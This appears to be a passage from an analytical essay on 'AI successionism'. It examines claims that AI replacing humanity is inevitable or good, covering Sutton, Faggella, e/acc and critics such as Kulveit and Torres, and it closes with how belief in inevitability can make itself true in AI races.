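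The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) has a milder version of the same problem. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) summarises Life 1.0 as organisms whose genes largely fix what they do, Life 2.0 as people, who can learn, and Life 3.0 as machines that can redesign both their software and their hardware. Numbering the stages like software releases makes the earlier ones sound obsolete, but nearly all living things are still Life 1.0, including the gut bacteria that people need to digest food properly.

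### What works without a purpose

Much of the case for the inevitability claim doesn't assume that evolution has a purpose, including Dafoe's argument about competition between groups and Hendrycks's about selection among AI systems. Midgley's objection to seeing evolution as an escalator therefore doesn't affect these two arguments. They may still fail, but only if the competition is too weak or people can control it.

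Cultural evolution can also involve goals in the ordinary sense, because people have them. Asa Gray's boatbuilders wanted better boats. Several companies say they want to build AI that surpasses people, and they change their methods when something fails, as a driver takes another road when one is blocked. It would be odd to deny that AI development has a direction just to avoid teleology.

But not everyone shares these goals, and a society that can aim to build AI can also aim to avoid it. So if cultural evolution is directed, that gives good reason to expect AI from a civilisation whose members want it, but none otherwise.

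### A law of increasing functional information

Some scientists think nature does have a general direction, and that they can state it as a law. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues (2023) argue that stars, minerals and living things all evolve in a broad sense. In each case, many parts can combine in many ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and some combinations survive better than others. Their proposed law is that functional information increases under these conditions.

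Functional information measures how rare it is for an arrangement to do a job at least as well as a given standard:

functional information = −log₂(F)

F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that meet the standard. For example, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible strands of RNA ten units long. If 1,024 of them stick to a certain molecule well enough, F is 1 in 1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If selection continues until only the best strand meets the standard, the functional information rises to 20 bits.

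This definition involves no purpose, and "function" can simply mean lasting a long time. A hard mineral has a function in this sense because it persists, and so does an organism that keeps itself alive. The law would drive evolution in the same sense that gravity drives a river.

The law is hard to test, because nobody can count all the possible arrangements of a cell and work out what fraction of them would live. It is also nearly true by definition, since saying that selection favours arrangements that do a job better already implies that they will become more common. The interesting cases are those where function declines despite selection, as can happen in very small populations when harmful mutations build up faster than selection removes them.

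The amount of functional information also depends on the job we choose. When a parasite loses its gut, its functional information for digesting food falls, but its functional information for clinging to its host may rise. The law allows both, so it doesn't rank organisms on a single scale from lower to higher. The increase can also stop. In the RNA example, no strand can have more than 20 bits, and evolution could exceed that only by making longer strands.

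Even if the law is right, it only weakly supports the inevitability claim. Functional information increases for whatever selection favours, and for most organisms that has never been intelligence.

### From "will happen" to "should happen"

Successionists add a moral claim to these forecasts. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in 2023 that we should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI but not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world should run. He also expected that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it,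 is inevitable.

This is a chain of forecasts, none of which assumes that evolution has a purpose. The last forecast is probably the weakest, because the most intelligent people don't generally run the world, though the gap in intelligence between AI and people might be much larger than any gap between people. We also can't work out how to feel about the result from the forecasts alone. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. Even if the result is inevitable, we may have reason to try to postpone it, as we do with death.

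Sutton needs a further premise to get from the forecast to approval of what it predicts. In a remark that Kulveit quotes, he says that we guide and teach our children instead of controlling them, and that AI "will be no different". This is a reason for approval, but it assumes that AI would come to resemble us in the ways that make us trust our children.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues for succession on moral grounds. In 2025 he held a symposium called "Worthy Successor". According to an extract from WIRED's report, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be an intelligence so wise that we would gladly let it determine the future instead of us.

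Faggella held another symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). According to the newsletter version, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. If AI could carry the flame further and have better experiences than any of ours, he asked, shouldn't we let it? When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

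Unlike an appeal to evolution, the torch argument rests on a moral premise, that what matters is how much good experience exists, not who has it. Many utilitarians would accept something like that. But the argument also depends on AI being conscious, and nobody knows how to establish whether it is. If we handed the world over to machines that felt nothing, the good experience would be lost. The argument also gives no reason why the present inhabitants have to go, since they could create conscious AI and continue to exist.

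Faggella's claim that we have a moral duty to bring about succession is also hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable. Nobody has a duty to bring about something that will happen whatever we do. If our efforts could make the difference, succession isn't inevitable, and people who don't want it have good reason to resist.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, has the same difficulty. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued in a passage that Kulveit quotes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy, and that e/acc should help this along. But a tendency that strong would hardly need help. It also isn't obviously a tendency towards intelligence, since a forest fire turns energy into entropy faster than a library does. Midgley had to argue that her opponents were preaching, but Vox quotes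 Verdon himself describing e/acc as a "meta-religion" that is about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence.

### The critics of successionism

Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that successionists often defend the claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, which is hard to deny, and then act as if they had shown that whatever succession we get by default would be good. He thinks a much wiser humanity might choose to hand over to something else, but that we are nowhere near wise enough. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that succession without their consent would need force or trickery.

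In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that the word "successionism" is too narrow. Torres objects that by writing about the movement under that name, Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström draw attention away from a larger group who want people to become digital beings. In Torres's view, Altman and Faggella disagree only about whether our replacements should descend from us. Torres also thinks that people who hope ordinary humans would live on beside such beings are fooling themselves, because we would be useless to them and in their way.

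The distinction is useful because someone can reject rule by alien machines and still want a future with no biological people. But Torres also counts Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the pro-extinctionists, partly on the grounds that the enhancements he discusses would probably lead to our extinction. This resembles the successionists' mistake of inferring that an outcome is good from the belief that it will happen. Torres infers that people want an outcome from the belief that their plans would cause it, but people often want things whose consequences they would hate. Usefulness doesn't decide everything either, since people spend a lot of money protecting animals that are no use to them.

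Kulveit mainly asks why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. That conflict is uncomfortable, so an idea that removes it spreads more easily. Successionism removes it very well, because it makes the builders heroes, puts them on the right side of history and promises a good future. Believing that the outcome is inevitable also helps, because people don't blame themselves for something they think they couldn't have stopped.

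This is a plausible account of why the idea appeals to people, but Kulveit gives no measurements to support it, and most people who build AI aren't successionists. A commenter on the essay objected that someone could explain belief in AI safety in much the same way, since it also gives people a heroic part in a great drama. That seems right, because such explanations work equally well for true and false beliefs. We still have to judge the arguments for succession themselves.

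### How belief in inevitability could make itself true

Dafoe's critics worried that people who think restraint is hopeless won't try it. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build a dangerous AI, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the company choosing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

Both companies would do best if neither built the technology. But a company gains from holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. If both think the chance is lower than that, both will build, and each will see its pessimism confirmed. If both think it is higher, neither will build. The technology and the companies' wishes are the same in both cases.

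If building alone would bring an enormous advantage, we should change the 3 to a 5, and each company then does better by building, whatever it expects the other to do. Belief in inevitability then has no effect, and only an enforced agreement could help. So the belief can be self-fulfilling only if the companies would prefer holding back together to building alone. Altman's and Amodei's calls to pace the frontier suggest that they might, though such calls commit them to little.

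The best evidence that the belief in AI's inevitability has mattered is how the leading AI companies began. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he thought, somebody other than Google should do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that year, and the email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has justified its work by saying that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Each company gave its rivals another reason to hurry. We can't tell how much slower progress would have been without these companies, but the belief clearly influenced the decision to start them.

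Some people act on the belief even more directly. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, whose company Mechanize aims to automate work. They say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Others are resigned to it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who said that permanent rule by AI wasn't the outcome he preferred, but that "we cannot stop" superintelligence at this point. He may be right, but if enough of his colleagues agree with him, they will keep building it even if it could be stopped.

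Beliefs about rivals have helped to drive earlier technologies too. Fear of a German atomic bomb led many physicists to work on the American one, although the German programme never came close to succeeding. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence of this, yet the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving. A mistaken belief about a rival can therefore start a project that continues after the mistake is discovered. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, is a commercial example. Chip companies planned their research around it because they expected their competitors to keep up, and this helped to keep the forecast accurate.

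Psychologists have found that people also come to like what they can't avoid. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, asked Americans about the coming presidential election and found that committed partisans rated either candidate's victory as more desirable when they thought it more likely. But Kristin Laurin found in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) that approval of San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles rose once the ban took effect, although it had been expected. Expecting a change may therefore reduce opposition less than living with it does. These studies concerned ordinary politics, and people may react differently to the prospect of being replaced.

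Saying that AI is inevitable can also provoke people into trying to prevent it, as it did Butler, who called for the destruction of every machine. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that superintelligence was arriving but urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. Members of Congress responded by demanding new limits on AI. If those limits hold, predictions of superintelligence will have helped delay it.
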